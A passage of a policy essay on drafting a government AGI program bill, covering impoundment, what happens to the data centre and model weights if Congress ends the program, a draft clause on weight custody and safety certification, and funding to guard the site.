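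An end date does not stop an administration from refusing to spend the money. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025), which Congress has not enacted, would add penalties for violating the Impoundment Control Act and require the president's budget to report expired or canceled money. An AGI bill could require the same report for its own account.

The last condition concerns what the program leaves behind. If Congress stopped it after two years, the site would still hold machines with $27 billion of their cost unrecovered, as well as the models' weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run the models.

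> If the government pays a company's remaining cost for equipment, the government may take ownership of it. If the company keeps the equipment, it shall deduct the equipment's market value from the fee. The Secretary shall hold a secure copy of all model weights, test results and training records made with program money. No one may run, sell or release those models until the Secretary certifies that they have passed the program's safety tests.

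Congress closed down a similar program with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the Manhattan Project's plants and materials to a new civilian commission. No comparable law covers model weights. They are harder to guard than plants and materials because they fit on a few storage drives, and they may contain years of a company's private research.

That mixture would drive suppliers away from the program. A leading AI company would probably build the government's model on its own commercial one, and might refuse to hand over a copy or to let an official decide whether it could sell the result. The bill could limit the government's copy to government use and apply the sales ban only to what the program added, although it would be difficult to separate those additions from the company's original model.

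Here the worry about rivals supports the condition, since an abandoned site would be an attractive target for theft. Guarding the site would take money after the program ended, which is another reason to give the security account no deadline. If Congress set aside $500 million of that account, a quarter of one year's security and testing budget, the Pentagon could secure the site and the weights while it decided what to keep and what to destroy.
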